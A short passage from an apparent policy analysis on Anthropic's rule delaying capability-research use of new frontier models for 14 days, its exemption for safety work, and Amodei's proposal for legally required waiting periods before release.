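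Anthropic announced one new numerical rule. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept following this rule as AI took over more research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. That is considerably more than he expects from the six-week delay, because the 14-day wait would apply again with each new model. But the rule exempts safety and security work, and Anthropic decides what qualifies, so researchers who want to use a new model before the 14 days are up have a reason to describe their project as safety work.

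Amodei doesn't think voluntary decisions like these are enough. He wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and to ban training or deploying models that cross specified capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Government officials would then have to judge whether safety had improved enough, using the same saturated tests and uncertain estimates that developers have now. Lifland thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given the state of the science, but would still rather let a government block a release than trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.
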